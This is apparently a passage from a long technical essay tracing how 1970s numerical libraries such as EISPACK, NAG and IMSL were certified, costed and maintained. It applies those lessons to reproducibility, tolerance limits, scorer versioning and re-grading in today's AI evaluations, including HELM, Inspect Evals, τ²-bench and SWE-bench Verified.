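
The team certified a version only after at least one site that had not helped to adapt it had run these tests. According to *Validation of EISPACK*, they used 82 matrices, ranging from trivial to pathological, and computed a performance index for each:

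$$\mu = \max_{1 \le i \le N} \frac{\lVert Az_i - \lambda_i z_i \rVert}{10\,N\,\varepsilon\,\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert z_i \rVert}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows in the matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the machine precision. The numerator measures how far a computed eigenvalue and eigenvector fail to satisfy the eigenvalue equation, so the index is a backward error divided by $10N\varepsilon$. An index below 1 was satisfactory and one above 100 was poor. The team chose the factor of 10 by experiment so that these limits would be suitable. Most, but not all, results on the certified systems were below 1.

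The sites also used EISPACK in real scientific work to see whether people could follow the documentation. After release, if a new user's index values exactly matched those from a test site with the same system, the installation was almost certainly correct.

Argonne's code centre released the package in 1972, with 34 routines. Seven people wrote the user guide, which they did not finish until 1974. A second release followed in 1976, with 70 routines.

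### The terms of the certificate

The certificate for the second release, *Certification and Availability of EISPACK*, begins with a table of 15 computer systems, giving the machine, operating system, compiler, working precision and test site for each. At Argonne, for example, the team certified EISPACK for an IBM 370/195 running OS/360 version 21.7, with three named Fortran compilers and "long" precision. The developers had also tested the package at Stanford and Harvard and on an Amdahl computer in Michigan, but they mentioned these tests outside the table.

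The index is relative to each machine's rounding error, so the precision column is needed to interpret it. Machine precision was $2^{-26}$ on the Univac 1110 and $2^{-47}$ on Control Data's machines. For a matrix with ten rows, an index of 1 therefore means a backward error of about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ on the Univac and $7 \times 10^{-13}$ on a Control Data machine. Both systems were certified, although the error allowed on the Univac was about two million times as large.

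A test of FUNPACK shows why a certificate should name the compiler. The University of Wisconsin ran the package on its Univac and found large errors where Cody expected almost exact results. Cody had never seen the compiler, but worked out from the test results that it must be ignoring parentheses and rearranging a formula. The rearranged formula was algebraically equivalent but much less accurate in rounded arithmetic. Wisconsin confirmed this, and Cody split the formula into two parts, far enough apart in the program that the compiler could not recombine them.

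Below the table, the project promised to examine user reports of poor or incorrect performance on at least the listed systems and to make any necessary corrections. The promise covered only unmodified copies from the official distributor. It would last for the "useful life of EISPACK", or until the developers judged that another supported and widely available library had replaced or absorbed the package. The certificate also gave the name, address and telephone number of Burton Garbow at Argonne, who would take the reports.

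In the distributed package, each routine's documentation included the certification statement, so someone who took a single routine with its documentation would also have had the terms. *Documentation and Source Listings* explains that the printed guide gathered these statements into one section.

The certificate never states that the routines are correct. The guide's *Introduction* covers accuracy separately, explaining that the methods are numerically stable and that the authors had "seldom observed" a backward error above a small multiple of $N\varepsilon$. They could hardly have offered a proof; in 1977 Cowell and Fosdick still considered formal proofs for sizeable numerical routines a long way off. Cody told Haigh that anybody who claimed their software was flawless was lying, and that NATS guaranteed only to look at a malfunction, fix it and make the correction available.

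### A promise with no budget

The NATS team worried that a certified routine might fail and cause somebody a serious loss, and they never worked out how far they would be liable. Their solution, which Cody called a "copout", was to say clearly at the start, as a government organisation, that the software might not be perfect, and to promise only to examine and fix problems.

Nobody set aside money or staff to keep even that promise. It was meant to be open-ended, but Cody thinks it "just lapsed" when NATS ended. Cody knew of no problem reports by then, and Moler believes Garbow never received a serious one.

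These are the recollections of two people who helped make the software, but the lack of complaints is fairly good evidence that it worked. Hundreds of installations had EISPACK and knew whom to call, and their users could check an eigenvalue and its eigenvector by substituting them into $Az = \lambda z$. There is much less evidence about the promise of support, because it seems nobody ever had to rely on it. A society that made the same promise for evaluation code, which changes far more often, would need to pay someone to handle the reports.

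Cody dropped the promise for SPECFUN, a later package of special functions that people used at their own risk. Cody estimated that 60 or 70 installations adopted it anyway. Many users were willing to do without certification when they trusted the author, but this doesn't show that they were indifferent to it, since FUNPACK had reached about 165 installations.

### NAG and IMSL

Two other organisations started at about the same time and built whole libraries rather than packages for one kind of problem. All three drew on the same handbook for linear algebra, according to Netlib's *1970's*. So in linear algebra, they differed mainly in how they tested, delivered and paid for the software.

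The Numerical Algorithms Group (NAG) began in 1970, when several British universities that used the same model of computer agreed to build a library together. Cowell and Fosdick describe how a routine got into the library. A contributor, usually an expert at one of the universities or a government laboratory, chose the method and wrote the code, tests and documentation. Other experts then judged whether the method was good and the routine usable. The central office used software tools to check the language, formatting and general performance. Finally, a coordinator for each range of machines oversaw adapting the routine to run on them, and the office stored the accepted version in a master file with its complete history.

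By 1977 the NAG library had more than 300 routines, each in both Fortran and Algol 60. NAG did not certify them in the NATS sense, and their quality varied, though it improved steadily from one release to the next. But NAG issued a new release about once a year, and it was trying to support itself on the rent that users paid for the library.

International Mathematical and Statistical Libraries (IMSL) was a Houston company founded by people who had helped develop program libraries for IBM. It leased about 400 routines to customers. Outside experts advised the company when asked, but its officers, who answered to investors, decided what went into the library.

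IMSL kept its prices low so that customers would try the library. It earned about $3.75 per routine per customer each year, or roughly $1,500 a year from a customer with all 400 routines. Writing a routine for the first machine cost about $2,000, so IMSL needed more than 500 customers to recover that in a year, before other expenses. The company lost about $350,000 in 1972, its worst year, and did not become profitable until the third quarter of 1976.

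### What a routine cost

Cowell and Fosdick give enough figures for a rough comparison, in the dollars of the time.

| | Total cost | Routines | Cost per routine | Person-months per routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EISPACK, release 1 | $528,000 | 34 | $15,500 | 3.7 |
| EISPACK, release 2 | $371,000 | 36 added | $10,300 | 3.0 |
| NAG, June 1970 to May 1976 | £1,025,000 (about $1.74 million) | about 300 | $5,800 | 6.1 |
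| IMSL | not given | about 400 | $2,000 for the first machine | not given |

EISPACK's first release took 126 person-months over nearly three years. Staff with doctorates or equivalent experience worked 96 of those months. US consumer prices are roughly 7.5 times what they were in the early 1970s, so the $528,000 cost would be about $4 million today, or nearly $120,000 per routine.

The cost gap between EISPACK and IMSL narrows when both are compared across the same number of machines. IMSL's $2,000 per routine covers only one kind of machine, and moving a routine to another kind cost about a sixth of that. EISPACK supported six kinds, for which a routine would have cost IMSL about $3,700. EISPACK's two releases together averaged $12,800 per routine, or 3.5 times as much. Cowell and Fosdick compare the two by volume of code and get a ratio of about three. They take this as evidence that "exceptionally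 high quality software is exceptionally expensive".

The NAG figures complicate that conclusion. NAG was cheap in dollars largely because labour cost less in Britain. Cowell and Fosdick estimate that the same 152 person-years would have cost about $6 million in the United States. That is about $20,000 per routine, more than EISPACK's cost per routine, even though NAG's routines varied more in quality. NAG also spent more working time on each routine.

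NAG's total covers two programming languages, more makes of computer and several years of upkeep, while EISPACK's developers started with excellent published algorithms, so the comparison doesn't mean that NAG was inefficient. The cost of a routine depended on much more than its quality. The totals don't separate testing from writing, so we can't tell from them how much of EISPACK's cost was due to certification.

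### Why governments did not fund more of it

NATS had shown that the approach worked, and Cowell and Fosdick had argued for expanding it. By 1977 they had concluded that expansion was politically unacceptable in the United States because it would have concentrated the money in one place. Government agencies were used to spreading funds for mathematical software among many groups, under headings such as "mathematics research" or "computing support". As a result, by 1970 nearly every major computing centre in North America had its own library. These libraries duplicated one another and varied in quality, but their users knew them well, and most would switch only to something at least as good as EISPACK. A national library would therefore have needed to match EISPACK's quality in every area of mathematics, which would have been very expensive.

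Britain had excellent research on algorithms but fewer libraries that worked on different computers, so a broad library of reasonable quality was immediately useful. Cowell and Fosdick think that spending as much as NATS did on one or two kinds of problem would have seemed "unacceptably extravagant" there.

They hoped that companies would take over production in the United States while the government paid for research and bought the results, but this happened only partly. NATS had ended by 1977, but Argonne and three universities were already using its methods on LINPACK, a package for systems of linear equations. Netlib's *History* lists more than a dozen later packages that NATS influenced, including LAPACK, which eventually replaced both EISPACK and LINPACK. Under the certificate's terms, support for EISPACK would have ended then, if it had not already lapsed. EISPACK and LINPACK also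 led to the first version of MATLAB, now a widely used commercial program for technical computing.

NAG took ten years to cover its own costs. According to Haigh's *An interview with Brian Ford, Steve Hague & Sven Hammarling* (2004), it began at the University of Nottingham but moved to Oxford in 1973 because Nottingham gave it too little support. It became a not-for-profit company in 1976 and has supported itself since 1980. In 2004 it had about sixty employees.

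IMSL rewrote its library in a newer version of Fortran during the 1980s. Tom Aird, who had been its director of mathematics, left in 1993 after a change of management. Haigh's *An interview with Tom Aird* (2004) recounts that the company then gave less priority to the mathematical library, merged with Precision Visuals, and tried and failed to go public. The company eventually became Visual Numerics. The library outlasted these changes. IMSL's *Appendix B References*, part of its online documentation, cites a guide to LAPACK published in 1999, six years after Aird left.

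## How closely should a repeated evaluation agree with the original?

The EISPACK team's standard for agreement depended on the user's system. A new user whose system matched a test site's could expect exactly the same performance index. On any other system, the index only had to stay below a limit. People who repeat an AI evaluation can choose between these two standards and a third, looser one.

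The strictest requirement is bitwise reproducibility, which means a repeated run must produce identical output, down to the last bit. A weaker requirement is agreement within a tolerance, such as scores no more than three points apart. It can also be enough for both runs to support the same conclusion, for example that a model is too weak at hacking to need extra safeguards.

Close scores don't guarantee the same conclusion. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a cyberattack test. If one run scores 49% and a repeat scores 51%, they lead to opposite decisions. Scores of 70% and 80% are further apart, but the company would add safeguards in both cases.

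### Why the order of addition matters

Even a correct program can fail the bitwise demand, because computer addition depends on order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company, gives an example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Double-precision numbers near $10^{20}$ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to one of them leaves it unchanged. In the same post, adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact total of zero.

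Fast programs rarely add numbers from left to right. They split a long sum among processor cores and combine the partial sums. The best way to split it depends on the machine and the problem size, which is why two correct versions of the BLAS can differ in their last digits.

Numerical programmers have two main remedies. The first is to fix the sequence of operations, which a mode in Intel's mathematical library does as long as the user also keeps settings such as the number of threads the same. This can be slower, because a sequence that works on both old and new processors can't use the newest one's fastest instructions. The second, reproducible summation, changes the arithmetic. It splits each number into multiples of fixed units, leaving enough spare digits to add the pieces without rounding, so the order makes no difference. James Demmel and colleagues at Berkeley built a version of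 the BLAS this way. It needs several operations for each number where ordinary addition needs one.

A fixed order doesn't make the answer more accurate. It only produces the same rounding error every time.

### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different texts at temperature zero, even though the model always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

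The cause is batching, in which a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch determines how the code splits its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, which the user can neither see nor control. Another popular explanation is that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. That can happen in some programs, but the company found that it is not the cause here, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor gave identical bits.

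The rounding differences are usually only a few units in the last digit, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and matter only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often they change the choice of token by running a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. With float16, a 16-bit number format, 62 of 32,640 choices changed, and in all 62 the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone twice changed none of the choices.

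A separate test compared three number formats:

| Number format | Binary digits after the first | Choices that changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 | 0.98% |
| float16 | 10 | 45 | 0.14% |
| 32-bit | 23 | 0 | 0% |

Bfloat16 keeps three fewer binary digits than float16, and the typical disturbance was about $2^3 = 8$ times as large.

These rates look negligible, but one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, an answer of 150 tokens would come out differently

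$$1 - 0.995^{150} \approx 53\%$$

of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes.

Scores can vary between runs, but much less than the generated texts do, because differently worded solutions often reach the same answer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the batch size, the number format, and the number and type of processors all affected the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero.

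### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant code adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman that Thinking Machines Lab generated with it were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The company had done little to optimise this code, and serving frameworks have begun to adopt the approach, so the slowdown may shrink. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and computing it needs.

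Some methods need less computation because they recompute only the near-ties. On the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, this meant checking 8% to 18.6% of the steps. They also tried training the model to prefer its first choice more strongly, which cut the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This training doesn't help evaluators, because they have to test the model as it is.

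A quick check for determinism can miss changes that appear only at certain input lengths and batch sizes. With 512-token inputs, batching did not affect the small Qwen model's scores at any batch size tested. With 384-token inputs, batches of 32 also had no effect, but in batches of 8 or 16 about 54% of steps changed slightly.

Even batch-invariant code may give different bits on another type of processor or after a software update. An evaluator who uses a company's hosted model can't install it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore warns evaluators that outputs vary even at temperature zero and advises them to run each question several times.

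Identical output is very useful for debugging, because any change must then come from the code or the settings. It is less useful for measurement, because a deterministic run would give the same one of those 80 biographies every time, and that one might not be typical.

### Re-running HELM's published records

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduce a common format and a public database for evaluation results. They used the format to compare HELM's published records with new runs, question by question. They re-ran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks, for 42 comparisons. They matched questions using a hash of each prompt and its first reference answer, then counted how many individual scores were equal to within a billionth.

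The team could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 examples with matching identification numbers, but none of the examples were the same. HELM builds a table of product pairs with pandas, a library for handling data, and samples rows using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The team confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of pandas.

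Fixing the seed is standard advice for making a run repeatable, but here it gave false reassurance. Comparing average scores could easily have missed the problem, since two random samples of 1,000 pairs from the same table should be about equally hard.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each of the three models. This benchmark draws tokens at random, so some disagreement is inevitable. If a model has probability $p$ of earning a particular point in each run, the two runs agree on that point with probability

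$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two runs each answer a question correctly with independent probability $p$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 92% when $p$ is 0.04 and only 50% when $p$ is 0.5, so no single agreement rate can separate correct code from faulty code on every benchmark. Batzner and colleagues consider the WikiFact result consistent with random sampling, although the official records stored one answer per question and the new runs stored five.

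Chance could not explain the largest gap among the matched comparisons, for Pythia on a reasoning test. The official score was zero because Pythia's answers began with a line break, which was also the stop sequence, so the harness trimmed every answer to nothing. In the new run, the answers were not empty and some were right. Both runs used the same HELM settings at temperature zero, but the official run apparently used a hosted service, while the new one used local software.

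Smaller disagreements remained on several benchmarks, mostly for Pythia, and the team could not determine their cause. Differences in number format, serving software or the copy of the model could be responsible. Such questions are hard to settle because 98% of the rows in the team's database are missing the name of the platform that ran the model.

### The 5% rule

Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations for the Inspect harness, tried a rule that a new implementation's results should be within 5% of the reference results (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). A larger deviation led to an investigation rather than automatic rejection. Investigations were fairly common, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to benchmark authors not publishing their exact settings. To save money, contributors often ran only a random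 sample of the dataset, up to $100 worth or 10% to 20% of the questions.

Chance probably caused some of them too. Suppose the limit means five percentage points, the new code is perfect and the model's true score is 70%. With 100 questions, the standard error of one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

The difference between two independent runs, each with its own questions, has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 4.6 \approx 6.5$ points. The limit is smaller than that, so correct code would often fail.

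| Questions in each run | Standard error of the difference | Correct code fails | Code that loses 3 points passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 40% | 55% |
| 300 | 3.7 points | 17% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.4% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | almost never | 99.9% |

Comparing a new run of 100 questions with a published score from a very large dataset works somewhat better, because only the new score is noisy. Correct code still fails this comparison about 23% of the time.

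As the sample grows, correct code passes the test more often, but so does code with a three-point fault (last column). This happens because the limit stays at five points even as the measurement becomes more precise.

A better limit would shrink with the standard error. This needs a safeguard, though, since a run of 20 questions has such a large standard error that almost any code would pass. The rule should also state the smallest fault that the test can reliably find. To notice a fault of size $d$ 80% of the time, while failing correct code only 5% of the time, each run needs about

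$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

questions. For a model that scores 70%, that is about 1,300 questions to find a five-point fault and 3,700 to find a three-point one. Many benchmarks don't have that many.

Inspect Evals has since changed its approach. The current template, in its *Make an Evaluation Report*, puts the difference from the reference score in the same table as a standard error and sets no pass mark. Contributors run the whole dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever is cheaper, and need at least 20 questions. With 20 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error of a single run is about ten points, so the comparison proves little, but readers can at least see that from the table. The library also no longer accepts code for new evaluations or enforces its earlier quality standards, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*.

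### Using the same questions and the same outputs

The table assumes that each run draws its own questions, but someone checking an implementation can reuse the original ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a score into data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. When the same model answers the same questions under two correct implementations, the data noise cancels out and only the prediction noise is left.

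Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. Its average score is 70%, as before. Only the 20 uncertain questions can now cause a difference between runs, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 20 \times 0.25} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

instead of 6.5. The five-point limit would fail correct code about 8% of the time instead of 40%. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces the standard error to one point, at ten times the cost.

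Wang's measurements suggest that real benchmarks also gain a lot from this. HumanEval has 164 questions. If two models score near 50% on different questions, answering each question once, an evaluator needs a gap of about 11 points to be confident that they really differ. The required gap falls to about eight points if both models answer the same questions, and to between two and four if the evaluator also averages repeated answers.

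Cancelling the data noise is right for checking whether two programs treat the same questions alike, but a claim about a model's ability has to include that noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models give exactly the same answers every time, the second isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. A leaderboard could therefore be reproducible to the last bit without showing which of the two models is better.

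Reusing the stored outputs removes the prediction noise too. Two versions of a rule-based scorer should give the same verdicts when they score the same text, so even one difference needs an explanation. A fault that changes the verdict on one answer in 200 would shift the score by at most half a percentage point, which is too little to notice when comparing two full runs. But comparing the verdicts on 1,000 stored outputs would show about five differences.

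### Where to require an exact match

A rule-based scorer can therefore be required to agree exactly on fixed outputs, as can the other steps that don't involve the model. Two harnesses should select the same questions, build the same prompts and compute the same percentage from the same verdicts. Comparing fingerprints of the prompts takes seconds and would have exposed the reordered product table before anyone paid for a run. For scores with decimals, a tolerance of about one billionth, like the one Batzner and colleagues used, covers rounding.

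Inspect Evals already requires contributors to write tests that give the same result every time, using mock outputs in place of a live model. For whole runs, its older guide, *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, asks only that repeats agree "within expected variance". That is the right idea, but someone has to state the expected variance as a number.

For example, with 500 questions in the same mix as above and ten runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so a limit of 1.4 points would almost never fail correct code and would usually catch a two-point fault. A specification could state that limit, along with the number of runs and the model it applies to. It would need a new limit for each model, because a model with more uncertain answers has more prediction noise.

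LLM judges fall between the two cases. If the evaluator has the judge's weights and runs them with batch-invariant code on the same machine, its verdicts on stored outputs should also match exactly. If the judge is hosted, the evaluator needs to state how much its verdicts may differ between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model being tested, which lets later readers see which verdicts changed.

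A tolerance for whole runs is useful only while somebody can still run the model. Once a company withdraws a hosted model, only the stored outputs can be checked.

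## How can scoring code be corrected without making old results misleading?

When maintainers correct a fault in a scorer, new scores can no longer be compared fairly with old ones, but if they leave the fault in place, the scorer keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a scorer rejects some correct answers. Model A got 70% last year with the faulty version, and model B gets 73% this year with the corrected one. If the corrected version would have given model A 74%, then a leaderboard that lists both published scores in one column wrongly ranks B above A.

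Corrections are easier to handle in numerical software than in AI evaluations. An engineer who gets a corrected eigenvalue can discard the old one, because it isn't needed for comparison. People use evaluation scores mainly to compare models, so one correction to the scoring code can affect every earlier result.

### Numbered releases and stable names

NAG numbered the yearly releases of its library, which had reached Mark 5 by 1977, so users could name the version that produced a result. Cowell and Fosdick write that NAG also kept a full history of every routine, which helped it decide which programming standards made routines easier to move between machines. Unlike ACM's journal, a library can drop a bad routine from its next release.

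Library developers also keep a routine's name and inputs fixed while they replace the code that does the calculation. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can now compute double-precision matrix products using faster low-precision arithmetic, falling back on ordinary arithmetic when the numbers in the matrices vary too widely in size. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading such replacements from A to C, depending on how tight a limit on the error they satisfy. A user could then accept a new version without expecting identical digits. Pass/fail scoring has no similar margin for small differences, since any change to a verdict reverses it.

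### Old behaviour that users depend on

Fixed names don't help much if the specification leaves some behaviour open. The BLAS and LAPACK have this problem with two exceptional values. Inf stands for a result too large to store, and NaN ("not a number") for a result with no meaningful value, such as 0/0. A NaN in the input should normally show up in the answer, as a warning. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, describe cases in which it disappears. Take the equations

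$$x = 0, \qquad \text{NaN}\cdot x + 2y = 1$$

An older version of LAPACK's solver returns $x = 0$, $y = 0.5$, although $y$ should be NaN because zero times NaN is NaN in standard computer arithmetic. The BLAS routines that the solver calls skip multiplications by zero, so the NaN never enters the calculation. LAPACK 3.6.0 introduced a version that uses a different BLAS routine and is more likely to return NaN, so upgrading could change the answer to the same problem.

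Another routine finds the position of the largest entry in a list. It returns position 3 for the list (0, NaN, 2) and position 1 for (NaN, 0, 2), although both lists contain the same values. Under the 2022 proposal, it would always return the position of the first NaN. Other researchers would skip NaNs and treat them as missing data, as the statistics language R can. Both rules are sensible, and the developers have to choose one.

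Any choice affects people who have written programs around the current behaviour. When a user sets $\alpha$ to zero in $C \leftarrow \alpha AB + \beta C$, the BLAS ignores $A$ and $B$, including any NaNs in them. Users expect this, so the proposal leaves it unchanged. Some users asked for more checks, some wanted all checks turned off for speed, and one request was "don't make me change it!" Even adding error codes was awkward. LAPACK uses negative codes for bad inputs and positive codes for failures during a run, and many programs probably test only the sign, so they would treat a new code with the wrong sign as the wrong kind of error.

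The team's ninth design keeps each LAPACK routine's old name and behaviour and adds a version with the new checks, whose name ends in "_EC". Both versions use the same core code. LAPACK has fixed some individual faults in numbered releases. But in September 2026 Demmel and colleagues reported that even the reference BLAS could still handle exceptions inconsistently, and that they had not yet written tests for this.

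Evaluation maintainers could copy the two-name approach by keeping the old scorer available under its old name, for anyone who needs to reproduce a result, and giving the corrected scorer a new name.

### Three re-gradings of τ²-bench

Re-grading stored outputs with a newer version of the scorer can introduce new errors. In the audit that found HAL's errors, Liu also re-graded public results from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using several versions of τ²-bench's code.

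The first case was a correction to the banking tasks in release 1.0.1. The maintainers warned users that banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable. They expected scores to only rise, except possibly on one task, and Liu found no pass that became a fail. But some models gained more than others, and the correction reversed the order of four of the 136 pairs among the official leaderboard's 17 submissions. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

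Release 1.0.0 had changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The maintainers listed these changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older result files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the models' averages moved by only −7 to +2.5 points, but this still reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

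The telecom re-grading went wrong. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent also performs the customer's actions. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. Release 1.0.1 had made replay more lenient so that old files would still work after tools changed, so the command printed warnings and still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17.

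A companion file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which is strong evidence that the name check was the cause. A volunteer had written a fix, but the maintainers had not merged it by 3 November 2026.

### Why a bug fix can matter more than a new feature

τ²-bench's banking correction reordered a leaderboard, but only the last digit of the version number changed, from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. This fits semantic versioning, a common way to number software releases. A version has three parts, as in 2.4.1. Developers raise the first when a change could break other people's programs, the second when they add a feature and the third when they fix a bug.

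In its 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three-part version numbers for evaluations. The first number is for significant changes to an evaluation's design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. The Network is right that every result needs a version label, but this ranking can mislead readers. Users of ordinary software mostly want to know whether an upgrade will break their programs, which a bug fix rarely does, but readers of evaluation results want to know whether two scores are comparable. A one-line fix to a scorer could change hundreds of existing scores, yet it would rank below adding a new benchmark to a library, which changes none of them.

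The Inspect Evals library versions both the whole package and each task. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* uses semantic versioning for the package, so a scorer fix counts as a "patch", the lowest category, below a new evaluation. Its *Task Versioning* page explains the task labels, such as 3-B. Maintainers raise the number whenever a change could make a model's old and new results non-comparable, including any change to scoring and any bug fix that affects results. They change the letter when users have to run the task differently, so someone comparing scores needs to check only the number.

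MLE-bench, the test based on data-science competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B in one week of February 2026. One change raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses this case to warn that a newer model might score higher only because it had more time. It suggests either rerunning the older models on the new version or running the new models on the old version. The first is impossible once a company has withdrawn an older model, and the second keeps any faults in the old version. If only the scorer has changed, re-grading stored outputs takes less computing than either. Re-grading can't correct for a longer time limit, because the stored outputs don't show what the older model would have done with the extra minutes.

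A rule like this would have flagged τ²-bench's airline changes, because they altered the scoring criteria. It might not have flagged the telecom problem, because a developer could easily see lenient replay as a convenience for users with old files rather than a change to scoring.

### Scores that expire

Version labels don't show how long a score remains useful. *Position* argues that every score should also have an expiry date. Under its proposal, ratings by crowd workers might be valid for weeks and controlled human studies for months, while a formal proof would never expire. An expired score would count as uncertain rather than disproved.

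The team behind the proposal had revised its own harness's output format 13 times in five weeks, because later analysis kept needing information that the harness had not saved. Without version labels, a script could compare scores from incompatible set-ups without anyone noticing. This is a good argument for labelling the format from the start, though it comes from a single harness. The case for fixed expiry dates is weaker, because the team has not tested the proposed periods and concedes that people could renew a date by re-running a benchmark without improving it.

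An old score also remains an accurate record of its run, but its value as evidence of a model's ability can weaken, for example when the questions and answers get into training data. OpenAI gave this as one of its two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the instructions. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other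 name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones its model had trouble with. But 82 of those tasks were flawed, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had prior information about the tasks and their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and solution when given only the task's identification number.

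Better tests could have repaired the flawed tasks and allowed the old outputs to be re-graded. But changing the scorer can't remove what a model has memorised, so OpenAI was right to stop reporting the scores. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and so has an interest in which ones people use, but readers can check its examples against the public code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement after checking it for memorised solutions, but audited the tasks themselves only later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. By then, the best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anyone who retires a benchmark should audit its replacement in the same way before recommending it.

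### A release procedure

These cases suggest a procedure for maintainers who need to correct a scorer.

1. Pin the versions. Give the scorer, task data, harness and any LLM judge a version label, and print the labels next to every score.

2. Keep the raw outputs. Store everything the model received and produced, the exact text that reached the scorer, the settings and an identifier for the code. Record whether the agent, the simulated user or the scorer performed each action.

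3. Re-grade the stored outputs with the old scorer first. If this does not reproduce the published scores, something is wrong with the logs or the replay, and a comparison with the new scorer would be unreliable. Then use the new scorer. If the code and the tasks have both changed, test each change separately, as Liu did. The command should stop if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run. A limit like this would have stopped the telecom re-grading.

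4. Publish the differences. List how many verdicts changed in each direction, every model's score before and after, and any changes in rank. Raise the comparability number if even one verdict changed. For an LLM judge, run the old version twice to see how many changes to expect without any correction.

5. Mark the scores that readers can't compare. If a model's outputs are missing, or the correction changed what the model saw or how long it had, run the model again. If that is impossible, move its score to a separate table. τ²-bench's 2.0.0 release does this by giving older results their own leaderboard tab. HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known issues and directs readers to a separate version without them. Put the list of known errors inside the downloadable archive as well, in a form that programs can read.

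## Who reviews and maintains shared AI evaluation code today?

Numerical libraries developed four roles for writing and maintaining code. A contributor wrote the routine, and an independent validator, such as an outside expert or a test site, checked it. A central office kept the master copy, and a supporter dealt with faults that users reported after release. Several shared projects now do similar work for AI evaluations, with many contributors but few independent validators.

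### How Inspect Evals reviewed contributions

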